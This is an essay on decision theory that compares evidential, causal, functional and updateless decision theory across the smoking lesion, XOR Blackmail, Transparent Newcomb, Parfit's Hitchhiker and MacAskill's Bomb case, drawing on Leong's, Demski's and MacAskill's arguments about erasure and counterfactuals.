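The smoking lesion is the best-known example of a correlation that seems irrelevant to choice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and raises their chance of fatal lung cancer from 1% to 99%. Smoking itself is harmless and gives the agent pleasure worth $1,000, while avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000.

If people with the lesion always smoke and nobody else does, the figures match those for Newcomb's problem. The agent's expected payoff is $990,000 given that it refrains and $11,000 given that it smokes, so EDT refrains. CDT smokes because smoking doesn't cause cancer. FDT also smokes, because the cancer doesn't depend on any prediction of the agent's choice.

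Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by asking what a CDT agent would commit to in advance. The agent would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, since this would cause her to fill the box. But it would refuse to commit to not smoking, since this would not protect it from cancer. The test uses only ordinary causal reasoning, and it also distinguishes a predictor who simulates players from one who tests their genes.

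EDT's defenders can reply that a smoker usually has better evidence about the lesion than her own act. In what is called the tickle defense, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that if the lesion works by producing a craving, the agent can notice the craving before she decides. Suppose 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke. An agent with the craving then has an 89.2% chance of cancer either way (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01), so EDT recommends smoking.

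The defense also works in the gene case, because once the agent knows its test result, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box. It is harder to apply to a predictor who simulates the agent's whole deliberation. An agent that knows it feels inclined to one-box doesn't yet know what it will decide, but the predictor does. To know as much as the predictor, the agent would have to know its own choice, and EDT could then no longer evaluate the alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defense can make EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem, but they interpret it as driving the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero.

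They also concede that the smoking lesion is unfair to EDT. Its statistics can't come from a population of EDT agents, so most people must decide differently from the agent, and the agent must not know this. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. The same doubt applies to the gene case, where an EDT agent must assume it is a typical player.

Levinstein and Soares discuss a case, from the philosopher James Joyce, in which such figures can mislead. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0. Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth about −16.7 according to EDT, and an agent following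 EDT doesn't shoot. If the agent instead keeps its probability of having the lesion at 20%, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

A lesion can't change what a fixed function returns, so Levinstein and Soares suppose that the lesion sometimes overrides the function. In the version they work out, the function is equally likely to be in control with or without the lesion. An FDT agent considers only the cases in which the function is in control, uses the 20% figure, and shoots. People who shoot still do worse on average, but many of them shoot because of the lesion, not because they follow FDT.

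Leong's *Counterfactuals: Smoking Lesion vs. Newcomb's* makes the correlation between the lesion, smoking and cancer perfect, so everyone with the lesion smokes. The lesion lies outside the part of the brain that decides, and influences it through hormones. One can still consistently imagine that the hormones never arrive and that a person with the lesion refrains. There is no similar gap between a program and its output. But a causal decision theorist can point to the gap between the program and the robot arm it controls, so physical gaps alone don't show which connections an agent should keep.

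### A letter about termites

The tickle defense needs a common cause that the agent can detect, such as a lesion or a gene. XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised, has no such cause. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts how the homeowner would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

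- The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner will refuse.

The letter explains the rule, and the predictor never errs. The four possible cases are:

| | Homeowner would pay | Homeowner would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

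Once the letter has arrived, the homeowner has no termites and loses $1,000 given that she pays, and has termites and loses $1,000,000 given that she refuses. An agent who follows EDT therefore pays. But paying doesn't remove any termites, and a predictor who knows that she follows EDT can keep collecting money from her by sending the letter whenever she has no termites.

Now suppose the homeowner chooses a policy before any letter arrives, when the chance of termites is 1%:

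Expected loss from paying = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Expected loss from refusing = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Refusing is better by $990. Homeowners who pay receive the letter 99% of the time and those who refuse receive it 1% of the time, but both groups have termites equally often.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-knowledge doesn't solve EDT's problem. Before the letter arrives, the homeowner's willingness to pay is no evidence about termites. The letter creates the correlation because it arrives in only two of the four cases. Her inclination to pay didn't produce the correlation, so noticing that inclination can't remove it. EDT refuses only if the homeowner is already certain that she won't pay and so never considers paying.

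CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay, but they differ on what would have happened if the agent had paid. Suppose a homeowner with termites receives the letter and refuses. Under CDT, if she had paid, the letter would still have arrived and she would have lost $1,001,000, so the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. Under FDT, if her decision function had returned "pay", the predictor would have foreseen it and the letter would never have arrived.

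The knowledge account can give any of these answers. The homeowner knows that the letter has arrived, that the predictor follows her rule, and that the chance of termites was 1% before the letter. She can't keep all three facts when she supposes each act, but she can keep any two:

| She keeps | She sets aside | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter and the rule | The 1% chance | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
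| The rule and the 1% chance | The letter | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| The letter and the 1% chance | The rule | $11,000 | $10,000 |

The rows correspond to EDT, FDT and CDT. A CDT agent might revise the 1% after reading the letter, but paying would still cost it an extra $1,000. Levinstein and Soares's formula for FDT gives $11,000 for paying instead of $10,990, because it includes the payment even when the house has termites and the letter would not have come. This error doesn't affect which choice is better.

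Under the epistemic criterion, the homeowner pays because she explicitly knows about both the letter and the rule. To conclude that she should refuse, she has to imagine that she hadn't received the letter, as Leong's revised account allows. She then needs a reason to set aside the letter rather than another fact she knows.

### When setting observations aside costs more

CDT and FDT agree that the homeowner should refuse in XOR Blackmail, but they disagree about a more ordinary kind of blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish damaging information unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000 and would also hurt the blackmailer, so the blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

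CDT and EDT pay once the program is running. FDT compares always paying $1,000 with always refusing and being harmed only when the blackmailer wrongly expects payment. If the blackmailer makes that error 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT refuses even after the demand arrives. FDT pays if the error rate is above 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

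Schwarz considers it insane to refuse when paying $1 once would prevent ruin and the situation will never recur, since the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He suggests that a designer who wants an agent to deter blackmail could give a CDT agent enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. This might work, but it changes what the agent wants, and FDT's defenders claim that refusing can be rational even for someone who cares only about the money.

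Schwarz's Procreation case is a stronger objection to setting observations aside. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. An FDT defender could question whether father and son faced the same problem, with the same beliefs and values. If they did, the son can avoid the conclusion only by keeping his knowledge that he exists, whereas the homeowner avoids paying for good news by setting aside her knowledge that the letter has arrived.

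### Where the knowledge account departs from EDT

An EDT agent can also refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail if it chooses a whole policy before the letter arrives, because the conditional probability of termites is then 1% under either policy. The agent can reach this verdict without a new kind of conditional by reasoning from its earlier state of knowledge.

Going back doesn't solve the gene case, because even before taking any test, an agent that conditions on a policy of one-boxing finds that nine in ten people with that policy carry the gene. More self-knowledge would remove the correlation, but it doesn't help the homeowner. An agent therefore can't get FDT's verdicts in both cases just by choosing to know more or less.

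Yudkowsky and Soares mention a possible evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on its function's output instead of its physical act. This would help when a lesion makes the body act against the function. It helps less when an agent knows its code but hasn't finished running it, because learning that the code one-boxes could still be evidence that it is the kind of code that carriers tend to have. The evidence disappears only if the agent already knows how common its exact code is among carriers. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski says that logical induction has so far provided only conditionals of this evidential kind, which match FDT's in some problems but not in general.

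The knowledge account departs from EDT when it lets an agent hold the chance of the gene at 50% even though its choice would be evidence about the gene. EDT requires the agent to use all the evidence that its act provides. The agent can justify the departure on the grounds that its genes don't depend on its reasoning, whereas a simulation of that reasoning does. But the agent must already know these facts about dependence before the knowledge account can use them.

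## Problems in which the agent has seen the prediction

The homeowner's letter gave her only a clue about how the predictor expected her to respond, but in Transparent Newcomb the agent sees the prediction itself. One box holds $1,000. The other is transparent and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent entered the room, a perfect predictor worked out what the agent would do if it saw the million. The predictor put the million in the transparent box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent walks in, sees $1,000,000, and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

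CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the million is already there. FDT and UDT recommend taking only the transparent box, because only agents that would do so ever see it full. The predictor forecasts only the response to a full box, so there are four policies to consider:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the agent sees | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Full box | $1,000,000 |
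| One-box | Two-box | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | Empty box | $0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Empty box | $1,000 |

A predictor who reveals her forecast usually can't be perfect, because the agent could do the opposite. The agent in the third row always tries to do this. It finds an empty box, takes only that box and leaves with nothing. The predictor has made no mistake, because she never forecast how the agent would respond to an empty box.

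No row has an agent that sees a full box and takes both boxes. An agent that sees the million and trusts the predictor can therefore infer that it will one-box. FDT also recommends one-boxing, but this agent has not selected it for its higher payoff, because its knowledge leaves no other option to compare it with.

### Erasing the full box, or relaxing it

Leong first handled this problem by erasure. The agent forgets what it will do, and it also forgets that the box is full, because knowing this would reveal its choice. Agents that would one-box on seeing the million and agents that would two-box are then both possible again.

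The original question was about an agent who sees a million dollars, which a two-boxer never does. To compare one-boxers with two-boxers, Leong therefore makes another change and compares agents by what they have at the end of the problem, regardless of what they saw earlier. One-boxers finish with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000.

Later that year, Leong decided that forgetting the full box was not the best way to describe this. Leong's *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (2019) starts from three claims that can't all be true of a two-boxer:

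- The agent sees $1,000,000 in the box.
- The money is there only if the predictor expects the agent to one-box on seeing it.
- The predictor is perfect.

Leong keeps the second and third claims and weakens the first to "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates it seeing one". A two-boxer satisfies the weakened claim because its simulation sees a full box, although the agent itself sees an empty one.

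The predictor simulates every agent seeing a full box, so the weakened claim is true of all of them and rules none of them out. Leong accepts that this is essentially the same as deleting the claim. He prefers the weaker version because it is easier to argue that the problem is still the same. He concludes that talk of erasure can be "incredibly misleading", and that one should ask which assumption to erase or relax.

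Some people read the "or" as the agent's own uncertainty, since an agent looking at a full box might itself be the simulation. Leong thinks they are confused, because the predictor may need to copy only the parts of a mind that make decisions, or might manage with general reasoning and no simulation. One commenter answered that someone could replace a person's neurons with tiny machines one at a time, so no sharp line separates a person from a simulation, and decision theory couldn't have different rules for the two. Leong was open to the boundary being fuzzy, but thought it bad practice to assume that every accurate simulation of you is you.

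### What counts as the same problem

Nothing in mathematics says which of the three claims to relax, and the choice changes the answer:

| What gives way | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really sees a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The predictor is perfect | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Leong says that readers of decision puzzles rely on social convention to settle which changes leave a puzzle the same, and that under this convention they can relax the assumption about what the agent sees.

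Leong later added that a puzzle's wording often shows which statements apply to every choice and which apply only to the actual one. "Omega is a perfect predictor" seems to apply whatever you choose, while "You find out that Omega will predict your choice correctly" might be true only of the choice you actually make. Similarly, "the box contains either nothing or $1 million, and in this case it contains $1 million" suggests that the first half applies to every choice and the second half only to the actual case. Leong saw that this could count against erasure, because nobody has to decide what to forget if the wording already shows which statements apply to every choice, and the problem is ambiguous if it doesn't.

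This seems right about how people read puzzles, but it is a weak basis for a choice. Causal decision theorists read the same words and treat the million as fixed. A robot in front of a real box has no wording to interpret, but it still has to decide whether to take the extra $1,000.

### Inputs that represent impossible situations

The predictor has to know what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, although no two-boxer ever sees one. Leong discusses this difficulty in *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?*, using Parfit's Hitchhiker. A traveler is dying in the desert, and a driver who predicts perfectly will take him to town only if he will pay her once they arrive. A traveler who never pays never reaches town, so supposing that he is there creates a contradiction, from which any answer about what he would do follows.

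If we say that the driver predicts whether she could consistently put the traveler in town, it isn't clear what it means for a traveler to be committed to not paying in a situation that can't arise. In addition, all impossible situations are logically equivalent, so an agent that responded to the situation itself could have only one response to all of them.

Leong's solution is to ask about an input that represents the situation:

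1. Take the observations that a traveler who pays would have on reaching town.
2. Convert them into a number that labels a model of the world in which he has arrived.
3. Give that number to the decision program of the traveler who never pays, and see what it returns.

The program returns "don't pay", so the driver leaves the hitchhiker behind. Every program does something with every input, even if it only crashes, so there is always an answer to what it would do. In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor can also run the agent's program on the input that represents a full box. Leong later realised that UDT already does something very similar, since its mappings include entries for observations the agent could never make.

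A commenter objected to Leong's claim that it is "meaningless" to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation. The commenter argued that if an input represents the situation, asking about the input is a way of reasoning about the situation. Leong acknowledged that "meaningless" might be too strong.

The commenter preferred to find every instance of the agent in the world and replace them all with a possible action or policy. This causes no contradiction, because the program that would have acted differently is no longer there. The hard part is finding the instances. If the agent's answer is "No", then in one sense it is equivalent to every "No" that anyone utters, and supposing that it says "Yes" would change them all. MacAskill's example of the US economy raises the same worry.

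Leong replied that this doesn't explain which property of a hitchhiker makes the driver leave him behind. In Leong's own method, that property is what the hitchhiker's program returns for a particular input.

Leong's device removes only one of the two impossibilities in Transparent Newcomb. It lets the predictor test a two-boxer without putting that agent in front of a full box. But suppose an agent's program returns "one-box" for that input, and the agent knows this. To work out what it would win by two-boxing, the agent must still suppose that its program returns something else, or that it runs a different program. The device gives a forecast for each program but no method for making that supposition. Leong says that it offers few hints about harder cases, such as what would follow if the 1,000th digit of pi were even.

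### A program that needs no forgetting

Another commenter saw no need to forget anything in Transparent Newcomb, because the predictor can simply show a simulated full box to a simulated two-boxer. To prove the point, the commenter wrote a short program in the language Haskell in which two-boxing is a consistent outcome. A program for the problem might look like this, where 1 again means one-boxing:

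```
def U():
    box = 1000000 if A("full") == 1 else 0
    seen = "full" if box > 0 else "empty"
    if A(seen) == 1: return box
    return box + 1000
```

The first line calls the agent's program on the input "full" whether or not the box will be full. This input is something the agent may receive, not a fact about the world, so there is nothing to erase. Running the program with each of the four policies gives the winnings in the first table.

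Leong called this "kind of cool" but thought it missed his point. A valid proof can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, and somebody has to justify treating the program as a version of the original problem. The problem is normally stated as "you see a full box", not "you or a simulation of ...". Taken literally, that wording leaves you no option but to one-box. Leong agreed with reinterpreting the problem but wanted the reinterpretation to be stated openly. The commenter then said the two of them didn't disagree, because Leong was justifying what people already did.

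This gives erasure a modest role. People had a workable version of the problem without it, and the doubts above apply to the appeal to convention that Leong uses to justify their version.

### Letting the predictor make mistakes

The contradiction also disappears if the predictor sometimes errs. In Leong's version of the hitchhiker problem, the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If she draws 1, she picks up the traveler whether or not he would pay. Otherwise, she predicts perfectly. Even if she drew 120, we can imagine that she drew 1, in which case a traveler who never pays could be in town.

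A predictor who fills the transparent box in the same way gives these average winnings:

One-box on seeing a full box: $1,000,000

Two-box whatever the box holds: 0.0001 × $1,001,000 + 0.9999 × $1,000 = $1,100

Leong cautions that an agent might reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one that errs very rarely. If so, we could infer nothing about the first case from the answer to the second.

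The knowledge account treats perfect and imperfect predictors differently, which is a problem for it. Once errors are possible, an agent that sees a full box has two options consistent with everything it knows. One-boxing pays $1,000,000. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and would mean that the predictor had drawn a 1. Leong's procedure erases facts only when a single option is left, so here it erases nothing and the agent takes both boxes. With a perfect predictor, the same procedure recommends one-boxing. Any error rate above zero, even one in a trillion, therefore changes the recommendation, although one-boxers would still do almost a thousand times better on average.

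### Refusing the dinner

Demski's example of the unwanted pudding supports his view that a choice can make a situation inconsistent better than Transparent Newcomb does. To complete it, suppose that Omega serves pudding to anyone who would eat it and curry, which you like, to everyone else:

| If served pudding | What Omega serves |
|---|---|
| You eat it | Pudding |
| You refuse it | Curry |

In Transparent Newcomb, FDT recommends the only option consistent with what you see. In the dinner problem, the only option consistent with seeing the pudding is to eat it, but FDT recommends refusing. Someone who reasons "I see pudding and Omega is never wrong, so I must be going to eat it" will be served pudding, and so does worse than someone disposed to refuse.

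The commenter who objected to the word "meaningless" explained that this reasoning is wrong because an agent in an impossible situation may be unable to tell that the situation is impossible. If the agent always concludes that its situation must be possible, it will be wrong in the impossible ones. These mistakes can harm the agent, because a predictor in the real world may be predicting what it would do there.

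Demski judges decision theories in Transparent Newcomb as he did in the smoking lesion, by the situations they keep their followers out of. He says academic decision theorists tend to fault UDT for leaving $1,000 behind, whereas he would fault CDT for making it impossible for its followers to see the million in the box. He adds that everyone understands the claim that a CDT agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, even though no CDT agent could be in that position, so people can already discuss actions that conflict with what the agent knows.

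Leong wanted a more careful wording, in which we rate the agent on whether it can be put in the situation at all, rather than on what it would do there. The difference has little effect on the dinner, since both of them would refuse the pudding. But it suggests a test for harder cases, because some agents do end up in the situation that their policy was supposed to prevent.

### A bomb in the left box

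MacAskill describes such a case, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will certainly burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing in it if she predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note telling you that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life ahead, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

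CDT and EDT take Right. FDT takes Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

To compare the policies, let D be the dollar loss from dying, and assume that the predictor tests how you respond to seeing the bomb. If you see no bomb, you take Left for free.

| On seeing a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong | Expected loss |
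|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, no loss | Bomb, loss of D | 10⁻²⁴ × D |
| Take Right | Bomb, loss of $100 | No bomb, no loss | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶. If you valued your life at $10 million, the expected loss from this policy would be $10⁻¹⁷.

Critics find the recommendation absurd because the person who receives it is looking at the bomb. MacAskill states this as a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring you, you should take the act that brings you the most. With the bomb in view, you know that one act costs $100 and the other kills you. He finds FDT's advice here much less plausible than the worst advice from CDT or EDT. You also have nobody to deter and no reputation to protect, so you get none of the usual benefits of being known to keep a policy.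 MacAskill adds that near-certainty would do just as well, in case someone objects that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of such facts.

### Judging the choice before the note

Demski defends taking Left by comparing the victim to a gambler who accepts a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, and loses. The LessWrong user Vaniver similarly points out that we don't call people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashes. If a trillion trillion people had a policy of taking Left, we would expect about one to burn and the rest to save $100 each.

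This rests on Demski's view that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a predictable way to put agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. The process in Bomb almost never puts an agent that would take Left in front of a bomb. He notes that this doesn't rely on unusual counterfactuals, because one can draw the problem as an ordinary game tree and look for the strategy with the best average result. Those who take Right also require the strategy to be best from each later point in the tree.

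MacAskill replies that judging by earlier probabilities can be silly. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. You should obviously choose hummus now. Demski agrees that you should, and says his standard gives the same answer. A policy can depend on what you learn, and "take whichever you turn out to like" beats "always take avocado" even by your earlier probabilities. In Bomb, unlike in the sandwich case, what you see depends on how you would respond to seeing it, so the best policy differs from the best act given what you see.

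Several commenters objected that Guaranteed Payoffs proves too much, because it requires you to two-box in Transparent Newcomb and to refuse to pay the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker once you are safe in town. Vaniver adds a bet in which you win $2 or lose $1 on a fair coin, but the predictor pays only if she expects that you would pay after losing. People who would pay gain $0.50 per bet on average, but Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to refuse to pay whenever you lose.

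MacAskill can accept these consequences. Like the causal decision theorists who would cultivate a disposition to one-box, he thinks it may be right to become someone who would pay the driver, even though paying is not the right act. Demski answers that FDT still has an advantage, because agents who use CDT or EDT would often choose to use FDT in later problems, while agents who use FDT would choose to keep it. This is a good argument about what to build or become, but it doesn't show that someone already facing the bomb should take Left unless the best act is always the one that the best disposition produces, which MacAskill denies.

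A further reply is that people resist FDT's advice because the example is horrific. People handle tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly, and most would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. We can test this reply by replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor err 1% of the time. A policy of taking Left then costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right when you see the fine costs $99. Taking Left looks less mad in this version, but someone who can see the fine still knowingly pays $900 more than necessary, so the horror explains only some of the resistance.

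The dispute also depends on what the predictor showed the simulation, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If the simulation saw no bomb, any sensible agent's simulation would take Left. The real agent would then see a bomb only if the predictor had made a mistake. In that version, UDT also recommends taking Right.

### Whether the knowledge account has a reason to forget the bomb

In Bomb, the predictor can err, so both acts are consistent with the bomb, the note and everything else you know. Leong's procedure would therefore have you compare the acts without erasing any knowledge, and you would take Right. If the predictor were perfect, only Right would be consistent with the bomb, so you would have to forget the bomb and compare whole policies, and Left would win. The knowledge account thus agrees with FDT when the predictor is perfect and with CDT when the chance of error is one in a trillion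 trillion.

An agent that might be the predictor's simulation could have a reason based on knowledge to doubt what it sees. One commenter on MacAskill's critique says that you should take Left because you are almost certainly a simulation. But you are almost certainly a simulation only if you are going to take Left. Suppose that the simulation is conscious, always sees a bomb and cares only about what happens to the real person. If you would take Left, the real person almost never sees a bomb, so the chance that you are real is about 10⁻²⁴. If you would take Right, the simulation and the real person both see a bomb, so the chance that you are real is about half.

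| How you treat the chance that you are real | Expected loss from Left | Expected loss from Right |
|---|---|---|
| It varies with your choice | 10⁻²⁴ × D | about $100 |
| It stays at one half | 0.5 × D | about $100 |

You therefore have to decide whether to hold that chance fixed, and your uncertainty about being real doesn't settle this. As another commenter observed, the uncertainty also gives you no reason to take Left if you care only about yourself. If you are the simulation, your choice makes no difference to you, and if you are real, taking Left kills you. A self-interested agent would still have wanted to commit to Left before opening her eyes, but she can answer that she made no commitment. Leong can't easily argue from this uncertainty, since he denies that an agent should think it might be the simulation.

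He could appeal to convention and relax "you see a bomb" to "you see a bomb, or the predictor simulates you seeing one". But people don't share a convention for Bomb. MacAskill states the problem so that the bomb is a fixed fact, while Demski takes the same statement to describe one unlikely result of a longer process, and each man's reading supports his own verdict.

The remaining reason to forget the bomb is that agents who choose as if they hadn't seen it do better on average. This supports taking Left, but it comes from UDT's rule of judging policies by the results expected before any observation. Someone who accepts that rule can compare the policies directly, as in the table of expected losses, without forgetting the bomb.
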